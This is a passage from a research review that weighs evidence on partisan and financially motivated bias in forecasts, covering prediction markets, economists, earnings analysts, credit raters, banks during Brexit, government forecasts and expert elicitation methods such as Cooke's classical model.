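The effect for the busiest traders is too small to distinguish from zero, and its margin of error excludes the estimates for people who made ten trades or fewer. Politics also cannot explain the overall direction of trading. Most of the money came from Democratic areas, where on average 28 per cent of the vote was Republican, yet 60 per cent of the money backed Republicans. People who made only one trade put 73 per cent of their money on Kamala Harris, and they favoured her in Republican areas too. The low price of her contracts may have attracted them.

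This is the best available evidence that prices can be fair even when traders are partisan, but it doesn't show that experience makes traders less partisan. Many of the busiest traders bought both sides of the same contract and tried to profit from changes in its price. They supplied about four-fifths of the busiest traders' volume, and their positions were unrelated to local politics, as expected of people who aren't backing a candidate. Among busy traders who did take a side, those in strongly Republican areas put about 20 percentage points more of their money on Republicans than those in strongly Democratic areas. The gap among casual traders who took a side was 31 to 37 points, so partisanship was weaker among busy traders but still present.

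The table may also understate the influence of casual traders. In Crane and Strumpf's model, the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the money each trader commits. Volume is a poor measure of that money because it counts the same dollar again each time a frequent trader reuses it. Traders with 100 trades or fewer made up only 7 per cent of volume but, judging by the paper's figures for purchases, spent 45 per cent of the money used to buy the two main presidential contracts. If they overrated one candidate by 10 points on average, they would move the price by 0.7 points at a weight of 7 per cent and by 4.5 points at a weight of 45 per cent.

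Crane and Strumpf also argue that the busiest traders paid fair prices. Traders with more than 5,000 trades paid an average of 51.8 cents per contract, and 50.8 per cent of their contracts won. That result is less informative than it seems, because a trader who buys equal numbers of contracts on both sides will always appear to have paid a fair price. If they buy Trump at 60 cents and Harris at 40, they pay an average of 50 cents and half of their contracts win, even if Trump's real chance was 40 per cent.

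The accuracy of the market's forecasts can't settle the matter either. In the last month of the campaign, Kalshi gave Trump a 57 per cent chance on average and had a Brier score of 0.185, while FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model gave him about 50 per cent and scored 0.252. If Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored about 0.325 and the model about 0.25. Kalshi also beat the models in the swing states, but those results were closely linked to the national one. FiveThirtyEight did better in 24 House districts, where people had traded only $236,000 in six days. That fits the idea that markets need well-funded traders to correct mistakes, though a few days of trading in one election is weak evidence.

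### Markets with limits and markets with whales

If neutral traders keep prices fair by outspending partisans, limiting how much each person can invest should make prices more partisan. The exchange PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract. It also had records of some traders' registered party, which is better evidence of partisanship than a zip code. In its 2016 market on Trump against Hillary Clinton, Republicans put 58 per cent of their shares on Trump and Democrats put 36 per cent. On the day before the election, PredictIt's prices implied a 22 per cent chance that Trump would win.

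Events with a 22 per cent chance happen fairly often, so Trump's victory doesn't prove that this price was biased. The gap between the parties is based on only 61 Republicans and 178 Democrats. In 2024 PredictIt gave Trump a lower chance than Kalshi did. One would expect this if the limit weakened the traders who set prices elsewhere, but this is a single comparison and the difference could have other causes.

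Traders who had donated to Clinton's campaign put more of their shares on Trump than otherwise similar traders did. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as insurance, because a bet on Trump would partly compensate the donors if Clinton lost. If they are right, the donors' stake in the outcome pushed their bets away from their own side, so their positions do not show whether their beliefs were biased.

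On Polymarket, which set no such limits, researchers can see every trade but not the trader's party. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, followed about 232,000 accounts through three events in the summer of 2024. After Joe Biden's poor debate and after his withdrawal, traders betting against Trump were the most likely to change sides or close their positions. After the attempt on Trump's life, traders betting on him were more likely to do so.

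Loyal Biden supporters would presumably have kept their bets on him after the debate, so the selling suggests that many traders cared more about money than loyalty. But a trader who bet against Trump may have been a Republican who thought the price was too high. The study shows how traders with different positions responded to news, but it does not test whether Democrats and Republicans responded differently.

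A rich trader with a strong opinion could also distort the price. In October one person used several accounts to bet on Trump, and press reports put the total at over $30 million. In *The Anatomy of Polymarket* (2026), Tsang and Yang report that large one-sided bets that month led other traders to bet the other way, and that the price did not move in extreme ways. By then a given amount of buying moved the price far less than it had early in the year. Even so, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 percentage points higher than Kalshi's in the last month, and nobody has established how much of that difference was due to the large trader. The size of the bet alone does not show whether the motive was political.

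Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, suggest that large investors are less partisan than small ones. They took Polymarket accounts that had bet only on Trump or only on Harris in September 2024 and compared the subjects these accounts traded in the following month. The Trump and Harris groups were more alike among the largest 5 per cent of buyers than among the smallest 5 per cent, who had spent at most $1.09. But people may trade on football or cryptocurrency out of interest, so a difference in subjects is not evidence of biased beliefs. When the researchers measured the share of money spent on each subject, the contrast between large and small buyers could also have been due to chance.

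### When a wrong price is not a partisan one

Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, questioned whether the 2024 prices were fair. They examined more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the campaign and found that 93 per cent of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78 per cent of Kalshi's and 67 per cent of Polymarket's. Prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges, and opportunities for riskless profit from those differences were most common in the final two weeks.

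These rankings seem to contradict Crane and Strumpf, who found PredictIt less accurate than Kalshi and Polymarket in the national race. But the exchanges offered different markets, and an exchange that lists more uncertain contests will have a lower success rate even if its prices are just as good. In Georgia and Wisconsin, where Crane and Strumpf could compare the same contests on the same days, PredictIt had a slightly worse Brier score than Kalshi, 0.193 against 0.182.

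Clinton and Huang's results are good evidence that the markets were inefficient, but they do not show that partisanship was the cause. If a contract costs 57 cents on one exchange and 60 on another, at least one price is wrong, but fees, investment limits or a shortage of traders could explain the difference. To attribute it to partisanship, researchers would need to show that prices lean toward traders' preferred candidates across many elections. According to Crane and Strumpf, Zitzewitz studied markets from 1880 to 2025 and found no sign that traders overpriced left-leaning or right-leaning candidates. That is stronger evidence against a lasting partisan lean in prices than anything from 2024 alone, although opposite biases in different years could have cancelled out.

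Individual forecasts can be biased even when the market price is fair. Crane and Strumpf found that an entirely Republican zip code raised the share of money that Kalshi traders put on Republicans by 56 percentage points when every trader counted equally, but by 8 points among the busiest traders. A survey or an expert panel usually counts every person equally, and nobody can make money by correcting its average.

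## Errors of professional forecasters by political side and financial interest

Researchers have looked for partisan bias among professional forecasters by looking up named economists and analysts in voter and donation records and comparing their forecasts with outcomes. Others have studied banks and governments, which can gain or lose money or power depending on what people believe about the economy.

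Most of these forecasters give a number, such as growth of 2.5 per cent, rather than a probability. The studies therefore measure directional bias and accuracy rather than calibration, but a biased number usually implies biased probabilities too. For example, an economist who expects growth of 2.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points, gives growth above 2.5 per cent an even chance. If party loyalty raises the forecast by 0.4 points, that chance rises to 58 per cent.

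### Economists and the president's party

The Wall Street Journal names the economists in its forecasting survey, so Kay and colleagues could look them up in records of campaign donations, voter registration and partisan employment. They identified the party of 122 out of more than 300, according to Lakdawala. Under Republican presidents, Republican economists forecast 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more growth than Democratic economists. That gap is 10 to 15 per cent of average growth, according to Wake Forest University. Under Democratic presidents, the two groups made nearly the same forecasts.

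A 2023 draft by Kay and colleagues, based on 111 economists, gives the averages behind this result. The forecasts are for growth two quarters ahead, and the errors are absolute, so they don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low.

| President | Democrats' forecast | Republicans' forecast | Democrats' error | Republicans' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 2.60% | 2.64% | 1.42 points | 1.50 points |
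| Republican | 2.68% | 3.11% | 2.80 points | 3.16 points |

After controlling for each economist and each month, the researchers estimate in the draft that the gap between the groups changes by 0.45 points between Democratic and Republican presidencies. The estimate stays between 0.37 and 0.50 whichever president they leave out, and controlling for recessions barely changes it.

It is harder to say which group is biased, because equal bias on both sides could produce the same table. Kay and colleagues describe the gap as Republican optimism, since the Democrats' forecasts hardly changed with the president. But suppose Republican economists are always 0.24 points more optimistic than Democratic ones, and everyone expects 0.28 points more growth under Republican presidents because of economic conditions at the time. If each economist then adds 0.1 points for their own party's president and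 subtracts 0.1 for the other party's, the four average forecasts match the table to within 0.01 points.

Republican economists were less accurate under Republican presidents. In the draft's regression, which compares economists forecasting in the same month, each group's average error relative to the other's was 0.17 points larger when its own party held the presidency. The result is statistically significant, but the significance calculation treats the economists' errors as independent, although they were all forecasting the same economy.

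All four US recessions between 1986 and 2023 began under Republican presidents. When growth falls below everyone's forecast, the most optimistic forecaster has the largest error, even if that optimism was reasonable at the time. Democratic forecasters' errors were also about twice as large under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones. The survey covers only seven presidents, so different timing of the recessions could have changed the result. The evidence that the two groups disagree is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the Republicans were the ones in error.

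If the Republicans were wrong, averaging would not have removed the error. In a panel with equal numbers from each party, an extra 0.4 points in the Republicans' forecasts raises the average by 0.2.

To test whether beliefs about tax cuts explain the gap, Kay and colleagues measured public attention to tax cuts with Google search data. Republican economists became more optimistic when attention rose, which fits that explanation. But Republicans tend to promote tax cuts when they hold power, so enthusiasm for the party could rise at the same time and also explain the optimism.

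The researchers found no partisan gap in forecasts of unemployment, inflation or interest rates, even though an economist who wanted to flatter a president would have reason to predict low unemployment and low inflation as well as high growth. In households' forecasts, by contrast, the partisan gap reverses when the other party wins the presidency. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026), which covers 12 US presidential elections, finds this pattern in people's expectations for the national economy but not for their own finances.

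The lack of a gap in unemployment also counts slightly against the tax-cut explanation. By a common rule of thumb, an extra 0.4 points of growth would lower unemployment by about 0.1 points over six months. The draft's estimate of the gap is 0.01 points, with a margin of error of 0.09. Still, an economic worldview fits the economists' forecasts better than a wish to please their party does, though party loyalty may have helped form that worldview.

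### Company analysts and chief executives

Chief executives' parties provide many more independent cases to study than the president's party, which is the same for every forecaster at any one time. In *Forecasting in a Polarized World*, Duchin and Lee (2026) examined three decades of earnings-per-share forecasts, using voter records to identify the parties of analysts and executives. They report that analysts from a different party than the chief executive forecast earnings 9 to 10 per cent lower, relative to the median forecast for the company.

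The study used two comparisons to show that the mismatch caused the pessimism. The first is between analysts from different parties who covered the same company in the same year, so it would not be affected if Democrats followed weaker companies than Republicans do. The second is between one analyst's forecasts for companies whose executives belonged to different parties, so an analyst's general pessimism cannot explain a difference between them. In this comparison, too, analysts were more pessimistic when their party differed from the executives'.

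Duchin and Lee also examined changes of chief executive. Before a change, analysts whose politics matched the incoming executive's and analysts whose politics did not made forecasts that followed similar paths. A gap opened once the new executive took over. As a placebo test, they checked whether a political mismatch with the previous executive predicted current forecasts, which it should not if the current executive's politics are what matters. The table shows the main estimates, with margins of error calculated from the paper's test statistics.

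| Party mismatch with | Effect on forecast, relative to the median | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Current executive | −9.3% | ±7.1 |
| Incoming executive, after the change | −26.8% | ±24.9 |
| Previous executive (placebo) | +5.7% | ±19.5 |

Duchin and Lee found no significant effect in their placebo test, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could be as large as the one for the current executive. The absence of a gap before the change of executive is better evidence.

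The headline figure of 9 to 10 per cent probably exaggerates the usual size of the bias. The calculation divides the difference between a forecast and the median by the median, which produces huge percentages for companies with earnings near zero. If the median forecast is 2 cents a share, a forecast of 1 cent is 50 per cent lower. The formula also reverses the sign for companies expected to make a loss. If the median is −$1, a forecast of −$1.20 counts as 20 per cent higher, although it predicts a larger loss.

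Duchin and Lee also measure the bias in standard deviations, which avoids these problems. On this measure, mismatched analysts' forecasts for the same company were about 0.04 standard deviations lower. The average spread of forecasts for a company was 24 cents a share, so the difference is roughly one cent a share. Both measures show a bias in the same direction, but one cent is usually much less than 9 per cent of earnings.

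They also report that political affiliation accounts for about a third of the variation in forecasts for a company. That figure is misleading because the typical company in the sample had only one or two analysts. If one Democrat and one Republican cover a company, the calculation attributes any difference between their average forecasts to party, even if one is better at the job. A consistent gap of 0.04 standard deviations between two equal groups would account for only 0.04²/4, or 0.04 per cent, of the variation.

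The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on pessimism. Duchin and Lee describe mismatched analysts' absolute errors as 12 to 15 per cent larger, but the estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. When they compared the same analyst's errors across companies and included only Democrats and Republicans, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The percentage is also doubtful, because it is based on a difference of 0.15 in a rescaled error, which means 15 per cent only if the average rescaled error is about 1.

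Another weakness is how Duchin and Lee identified the analysts. The earnings database gives only a surname and an initial, such as "D. Lee", and hides employers' names. They used LinkedIn to find financial analysts who might be the right person, then searched for all of them in voter records. They assigned a party only if every match belonged to the same one, but it could still be the wrong party if none of the matches was the right person.

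Random errors in matching analysts to parties would normally hide a bias instead of creating one. If a fifth of the analysts were matched to the wrong party, the measured gap would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the true one. Poor matching is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But it makes the larger estimates harder to believe, since at that error rate a measured gap of 9 per cent would imply a true gap of 15 per cent.

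#### Whether analysts need to know the executive's party

Duchin and Lee argue that the bias can arise even when analysts don't know an executive's party, because analysts' politics affect how they interpret what executives say. To test this, they had a language model classify statements in companies' earnings calls with analysts. Executives were gloomier about both the economy and their own company when the other party held the presidency.

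Duchin and Lee found that analysts' forecasts responded less to an executive's gloom about the economy, and more to gloom about the company, when the analyst and the executive were from different parties. Both differences were significant only at the 10 per cent level. For example, if a Republican executive complains about the economy under a Democratic president, a Republican analyst is likely to share that gloom. A Democratic analyst may dismiss it, but take the executive's warnings about the company more seriously.

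This explains how the gap might vary between calls, but not why it exists. In the same analysis, mismatched analysts' forecasts were about 9 per cent lower even when an executive's tone was average. Some analysts may also know or guess an executive's politics. It would help to compare executives who donate publicly to a party with those who keep their politics private, since only the first group gives analysts a clear reason to take sides.

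For now, a shared outlook on business seems a slightly better explanation than party loyalty. Politics may matter more in analysts' relations with their colleagues. Analysts whose party differed from that of most analysts at their firm were 2.4 percentage points more likely to leave within a year, when the usual rate was about 11 per cent. Over time, such departures could leave firms with analysts who share the same political bias.

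### Credit ratings and the president's policies

Credit ratings are also a kind of forecast, since they grade how likely a company is to repay its debts. In *Partisan Professionals*, Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2018) linked 449 analysts at the three largest rating agencies to voter records and studied their ratings of 1,778 US companies from 2000 to 2015. Like Duchin and Lee in their first comparison, they compared analysts from different parties who covered the same company at the same time.

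Analysts who did not belong to the president's party lowered their ratings by 0.015 notches more per quarter than other analysts, where a notch is one step on the rating scale. If this gap built up steadily, it would reach about a quarter of a notch over a four-year term. The gap was larger when newspapers reported more conflict between the parties, and among analysts who voted often. *Partisan Professionals*, in its 2021 journal version, also reports that the two parties' analysts diverged sharply around the 2016 election.

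These patterns could reflect party loyalty, but frequent voters probably also have stronger views about policy. The president's party made no difference to ratings of foreign companies, or of US companies with little exposure to political decisions. This is the most informative result, because an analyst who was merely depressed that their party had lost an election would probably have been more pessimistic about those companies too. Kempf and Tsoutsoura conclude that the analysts disagreed about what the president's policies would do to companies. Their evidence for this explanation is stronger than the other studies' evidence for theirs.

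They also tried to find out which analysts were wrong by comparing rating changes with later changes in companies' borrowing costs. Analysts opposed to the president seem to have been less accurate, but this is much less certain than the results on the ratings themselves. If so, the pattern is the opposite of the one Kay and colleagues found, in which Republican economists did worse when their own party held the presidency. Professionals do not seem to be consistently more or less accurate when their party is out of power.

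Duchin and Lee's results only partly agree with these. A mismatch with the president predicted how analysts revised their earnings forecasts but had no clear effect on the level of the forecasts. A mismatch with the chief executive affected the level but not the revisions. Duchin and Lee argue that views of an executive shape an analyst's long-run expectations, while views of a president affect responses to news. That is possible, but analysts who became gloomier when a new executive arrived must have revised their forecasts down, so there should be at least some effect on revisions.

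### Banks and the Brexit referendum

A bank can have a financial interest in the result of a vote without supporting a party. The banks studied by Bizzotto and colleagues lost an average of 16 per cent of their stock market value in the two days after Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, so they had an outcome stake in persuading voters to remain. Using a monthly survey by the UK Treasury, the researchers compared the growth forecasts of banks and other financial institutions with those of forecasters who had less to lose, such as universities and consultancies.

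Before the vote, when forecasters assumed that Britain would remain in the EU, financial institutions and other forecasters gave similar growth forecasts for 2017. In the first survey after the vote, in July 2016, financial institutions forecast 0.73 percentage points less growth than the others did. The average gap fell to 0.36 points over the following months and had almost disappeared by the end of the year. The economy grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2017, while the average forecast in July had been only 0.48 per cent, so forecasters without a stake were also too pessimistic, though less so than the financial institutions.

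Among financial institutions, those that the British media quoted more often were more pessimistic by a further 0.42 points. Bizzotto and colleagues think these institutions exaggerated more because they had more influence over voters. They measured media coverage in 2015, before the government announced the referendum, so gloomy forecasts about Brexit could not have caused the coverage. Forecasters who appeared often in newspapers popular with Leave supporters or undecided voters were also more pessimistic. Those who appeared mainly in newspapers popular with Remain supporters were not, although institutions trying to please readers would have had the most reason to exaggerate there.

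The main difficulty is that the researchers could see most individual forecasts for Leave only in July, when forecasts could no longer influence the vote. The survey asked each forecaster for a forecast under the most likely outcome, which before the referendum was a vote to remain. The researchers assume that forecasters had given the same figures for Leave before the vote. Their model predicts this, so assuming it weakens the test of the model.

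Some evidence supports the assumption. Another survey asked forecasters before the vote what they expected if Leave won, and its average matched the average just after the vote. The Economist Intelligence Unit, one of the few forecasters whose individual figures are available for both months, also kept its forecast unchanged. However, the gap between banks and other forecasters may still have changed, because banks could have become gloomier after the vote while others became more optimistic, leaving the average unchanged.

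The banks could also have believed their forecasts. Their shares had just collapsed, and people who work in finance may expect damage to finance to spread quickly to the rest of the economy. Bizzotto and colleagues checked whether banks had also become unusually pessimistic after the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in 2008, the September 2001 attacks in the United States and the French vote against a European constitution in 2005. They found no such pessimism. The comparison with 2008 is the most persuasive, because banks were at the centre of that crisis too.

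The researchers argue that sincere beliefs should not depend on how often the media quote a forecaster. This argument works only if the quoted and unquoted banks were otherwise alike. The banks quoted most may also be larger or have more business in London, and so have had more to lose and more reason to worry. The gap faded, but that does not settle the question either, since an honest pessimist would also have raised the forecast as better economic news arrived.

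On balance, financial interest explains the whole pattern better than identity does. The gap appeared when the banks' business was under threat, was larger among the more influential banks and disappeared within months. A gap caused by political identity would probably have lasted longer. But the study cannot establish whether the banks were deliberately misleading voters or had come to believe what suited them.

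### Governments before elections

Governments publish growth forecasts before every election, so researchers can test for bias across more than one election. Cipullo and Reslow (2022), in *Electoral Cycles in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden overstated growth by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points before elections. To separate this bias from constant optimism, they compared each government's forecasts with those other forecasters made at the same time, and checked whether the difference was larger before an election than after it, and larger in election years than in other years.

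The timing of the bias suggests that governments worried about being caught. US elections take place in November, when most of the year's economic data are available, and the US government overstated growth for the following year but not for the current one. The British elections in the sample took place in spring, and the British government overstated growth for the election year. Sweden votes in September, and its government overstated growth for both years.

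In the United States, the bias was larger when the president could run again, when the president's party controlled both houses of Congress, and when the election looked close. Political identity alone would not predict these differences. A president in a final term is presumably as loyal to the party as one in a first term, but has less to gain from an optimistic forecast. In Sweden, the finance ministry's forecasts followed the electoral cycle, but those of other public agencies did not.

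In 2010 a new British government gave official forecasting to an independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility, partly to prevent political interference. Forecasts became more accurate overall, but Cipullo and Reslow still found too much optimism before elections. Independence may not have removed the political pressure, or the optimism may have had another cause, such as the requirement that the Office base its forecasts on the government's stated policies even when it doubts that the government will carry them out. Britain held only three general elections between the reform and the study, so the result could also be due to chance.

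Cipullo and Reslow acknowledge that they cannot tell whether governments knowingly alter their forecasts or become overconfident during campaigns. Either way, the bias rises and falls with what a government stands to gain, which fits an interest in winning better than it fits political identity or economic beliefs.

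## Expert elicitation panels and the affiliations of their members

Governments sometimes need a forecast that can't be derived from data, such as the cost of a type of reactor that nobody has built. They may then use expert elicitation, a set procedure for asking a panel of specialists for probabilities. Panel members usually have less to gain from publicity than a bank that publishes its forecasts, but their employer or field may still affect their answers.

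### How an elicitation runs

Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, combined three elicitations that illustrate the usual steps. The organisers recruited 67 experts from universities, companies and public institutions in the United States and Europe, and asked each what various reactors would cost to build in 2030, per kilowatt of capacity.

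The experts each gave a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile for the cost. They thought the true cost was equally likely to be above or below their median, with a 10 per cent chance of falling below their 10th percentile and the same chance of exceeding their 90th. The average answers were about $3,800, $4,900 and $6,500. An expert who gave those figures would be 80 per cent sure that the cost was between $3,800 and $6,500.

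Seventeen of the experts later met to discuss their reasons, but only a few changed their estimates, and only slightly. The last step is to combine the answers, often with a simple average. If the experts' errors depend on who employs them, that average will depend on whom the organisers invited.

### Toxicologists and cancer in animals

Surveys in three countries asked toxicologists whether we can be reasonably certain that a chemical will cause cancer in humans if a study shows that it causes cancer in animals. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic) describes the US survey. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) describes the 1993 repeat in Canada, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) describes the 1994 repeat in Britain. The table shows the percentage in each group who agreed.

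| Survey | Toxicologists | Industry | Academics | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 170 | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 150 | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 312 | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Industry toxicologists were the least likely to agree in every country. The Canadian gap between industry and academics has a margin of error of about 20 points and the British one about 13, so neither is convincing alone. Averaging the two, with more weight on the larger British survey, gives a gap of about 12 points with a margin of error of 11.

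In Britain, 51.7 per cent of industry toxicologists and 36.9 per cent of academics agreed with the general statement that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. When the statement specified evidence of cancer, agreement was 22 percentage points lower in industry and 2 points higher among academics. In Canada, it was 26 points lower in industry and 13 points lower among academics. Industry toxicologists seem to trust animal tests less when the results suggest that a chemical is harmful.

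That looks like motivated reasoning, but it could also reflect differences in professional experience. Slovic and colleagues note that the Canadian industry toxicologists had more experience of testing products and working with humans, while academics did more research. People who assess risks for a living may know more reasons why tumours in heavily dosed rats are weak evidence of risk to humans. In Britain, 85.5 per cent of all the toxicologists agreed that some animal studies exaggerate human risk because the cancers occur only at high doses.

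The difference in sex ratio cannot explain much of the gap. Women made up 38.1 per cent of the British academics and 22.9 per cent of the industry toxicologists, and they were more likely than men to agree with the statement about cancer. But even if women had been 20 percentage points more likely to agree, the difference in sex ratio would account for only about 3 points of the gap.

None of these surveys can show which group was wrong, because the statement is too general to check against an outcome. They also recorded agreement rather than probabilities. The gap could come from an outcome stake, since an employer may lose money if a chemical is banned, or from the kind of person who chooses to work in industry.

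### Scientists and nuclear risks

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) reports a survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government saw greater risks than business consultants and scientists at federal organisations or private laboratories.

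*From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) compared views on how low doses of radiation affect the risk of cancer. It surveyed 872 scientists at US national laboratories and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of nuclear programmes. All had a master's degree or a doctorate. The table shows which relationship between dose and risk each group thought most likely.

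| Relationship between dose and cancer | Laboratory scientists | Union members |
|---|---|---|
| Little effect below a threshold | 70.2% | 47.7% |
| Risk proportional to dose | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| Low doses disproportionately harmful | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Don't know | 15.2% | 21.4% |

The two groups differed in the direction their politics would suggest, but the threshold was the most popular answer in both. In 2005 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence favoured risk proportional to dose. If the committee was right, most laboratory scientists and nearly half of the Union's members had underestimated the risk of low doses, and a panel balanced between the two groups would have done the same. However, the committee's conclusion is itself a judgement rather than an observed outcome, and the committee acknowledged that uncertainties remained.

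The two groups also differed in field. Engineers made up 47 per cent of the laboratory sample and 11 per cent of the Union's, while life scientists made up 4 per cent and 29 per cent respectively. Because people choose to join the Union, their views on radiation may be a cause of membership as well as a result of it.

Barke and colleagues separately asked which relationship regulators should assume when setting safety standards. About half of each group, excluding those who answered "don't know", chose a more cautious assumption than the one they believed. An organiser who asks only for a "safe" estimate will therefore get a mix of beliefs and values.

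### Energy experts and their employers

In the nuclear elicitations, the main estimates are that industry experts expected costs about 37 per cent higher than academics did, and public-sector experts about 15 per cent higher. Reading the differences in logarithms directly as percentages gives about 32 and 14 per cent instead. The calculation treats 393 cost estimates as independent, although they came from only 67 people, so the gaps are less certain than the published significance levels imply.

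The industry experts' high cost estimates ran against their most obvious interest, since a company that wants to sell reactors would presumably like people to expect low costs. Anadón and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more about labour, licensing and permits. They similarly suggest that Europeans expected higher costs than Americans because Europe had more recent experience of building reactors and going over budget. Differences in information explain these gaps at least as well as loyalty does, although an industry expert hoping for subsidies could also have a reason to give a high figure.

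Whatever causes academics and industry experts to differ, the mix of experts on a panel affects its average estimate. Suppose academics expect a cost of $4,000 and industry experts expect 37 per cent more, or $5,480. A panel with three academics for every industry expert will average $4,370, and one with the opposite mix will average $5,110.

Affiliation also predicts how confident experts are. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, collected 19 elicitations with 215 experts on five energy technologies. Relative to their medians, academics gave ranges about 12 per cent wider than private-sector experts. The elicitation method made a larger difference, with experts interviewed in person giving ranges 33 per cent wider than those who answered online or by post. Experts are usually overconfident, so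 wider ranges are probably an improvement, but we can't tell whether they were wide enough without comparing them with outcomes.

Nobody can score forecasts for 2030 yet, but Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked older forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Simple models that extrapolated past trends came closer than the experts, and their ranges captured the actual costs more successfully. Both underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

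The comparison suggests that the experts shared an error that a better balance of employers would not have removed. Because it was between methods rather than employers, it does not show whether academics or industry experts did better.

### Cooke's classical model

An organiser can give more weight to experts who have shown that they are well calibrated, instead of balancing affiliations. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, the classical model. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that experts answer both target questions, which are the ones the organiser cares about, and calibration questions, also called seed questions, which come from the same field and have answers that the organiser knows or will soon learn.

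Suppose three experts each give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for 20 seed questions. These percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, about one of the 20 true answers will fall below the 5th percentile, nine in each of the two middle intervals and one above the 95th.

To score an expert, let s be the share of true answers that fell in an interval, p the share that should have, and N the number of seed questions. The organiser calculates

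2N × the sum of s ln(s/p) over the four intervals.

This statistic is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability, under a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance.

The information score is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. It is the sum of p ln(p/r) over the intervals between the expert's percentiles, where p is the probability of each interval and r is the share of the plausible range it covers. If plausible answers run from 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23. Hanea and Nane describe how the calibration and information scores combine into weights in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Usually the organiser multiplies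 them and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff, here 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 84% |
| Bolder | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.13 | 16% |
| Overconfident | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.6 | 0 (below cutoff) | 0% |

The overconfident expert gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fell outside them. Narrow ranges cannot make up for poor calibration, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores rarely differ more than a few-fold. The organiser then averages the experts' probability distributions for each target question, using weights based on these scores.

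#### The validation record

Researchers have compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and 2015. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the data and scoring. Performance weights did better in all but one study. But this test used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which is the main criticism of the early evidence for the Classical Model. An expert who was lucky on those questions would get a large weight and also make the combined forecast look good.

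A fairer test is to set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the result on the rest, as several researchers cited in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) tried to do. When 80 per cent of the seed questions were used to set the weights, performance weights still scored better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. They did so because their combined ranges were much narrower, although equal weights were better calibrated.

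The gains in accuracy also come only partly from weighting experts by performance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared several methods with a plain average of the experts' medians. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights, and taking the median of the result, improved predictions by 29 per cent. That was about two-thirds of the 43 per cent improvement achieved with performance weights.

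### Whether neutral seed questions reveal a bias on charged ones

Seed questions can reveal habits that affect all of an expert's answers, such as giving ranges that are too narrow, but not a bias that appears only when the expert has a stake in the answer. For example, politics affected how the credit analysts studied by Kempf and Tsoutsoura rated US companies but not foreign ones, so seed questions about foreign companies would not have revealed this bias.

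Performance weights can make such a bias worse. Suppose the cautious expert in the table works for a chemical company and overstates the probability that its product is safe by 10 percentage points, while the other two experts are unbiased. With equal weights, the combined probability is 3.3 points too high. With performance weights, it is 8.4 points too high, because the biased expert did best on the neutral questions. If the overconfident expert were biased instead, performance weights would remove the bias.

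The validation studies cannot show how often this happens, because they test experts on more seed questions of the same kind. An organiser would need charged seed questions, such as the results of unpublished safety tests on similar products. The correct answers should favour the company on some questions and not on others, so that the organiser can distinguish bias toward one side from ordinary overconfidence.

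Detecting a moderate lean in one expert would take many charged questions with known answers. If an expert's medians are half a standard deviation too close to the preferred answer, the truth will fall on the side of the median away from that answer about 69 per cent of the time instead of 50. Detecting this reliably takes about 54 independent questions, by the calculation used earlier for signed errors. Panels typically answer ten or twenty seed questions in total. Some subjects have hardly any charged questions with known answers, so they require other methods.

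### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol tries to improve experts' answers before anyone combines them. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, describes five steps:

1. The organiser recruits a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private, anonymous estimate.
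3. The organiser combines the estimates and shows the experts how theirs compare.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion.
5. Each expert gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organiser combines these into the final answer.

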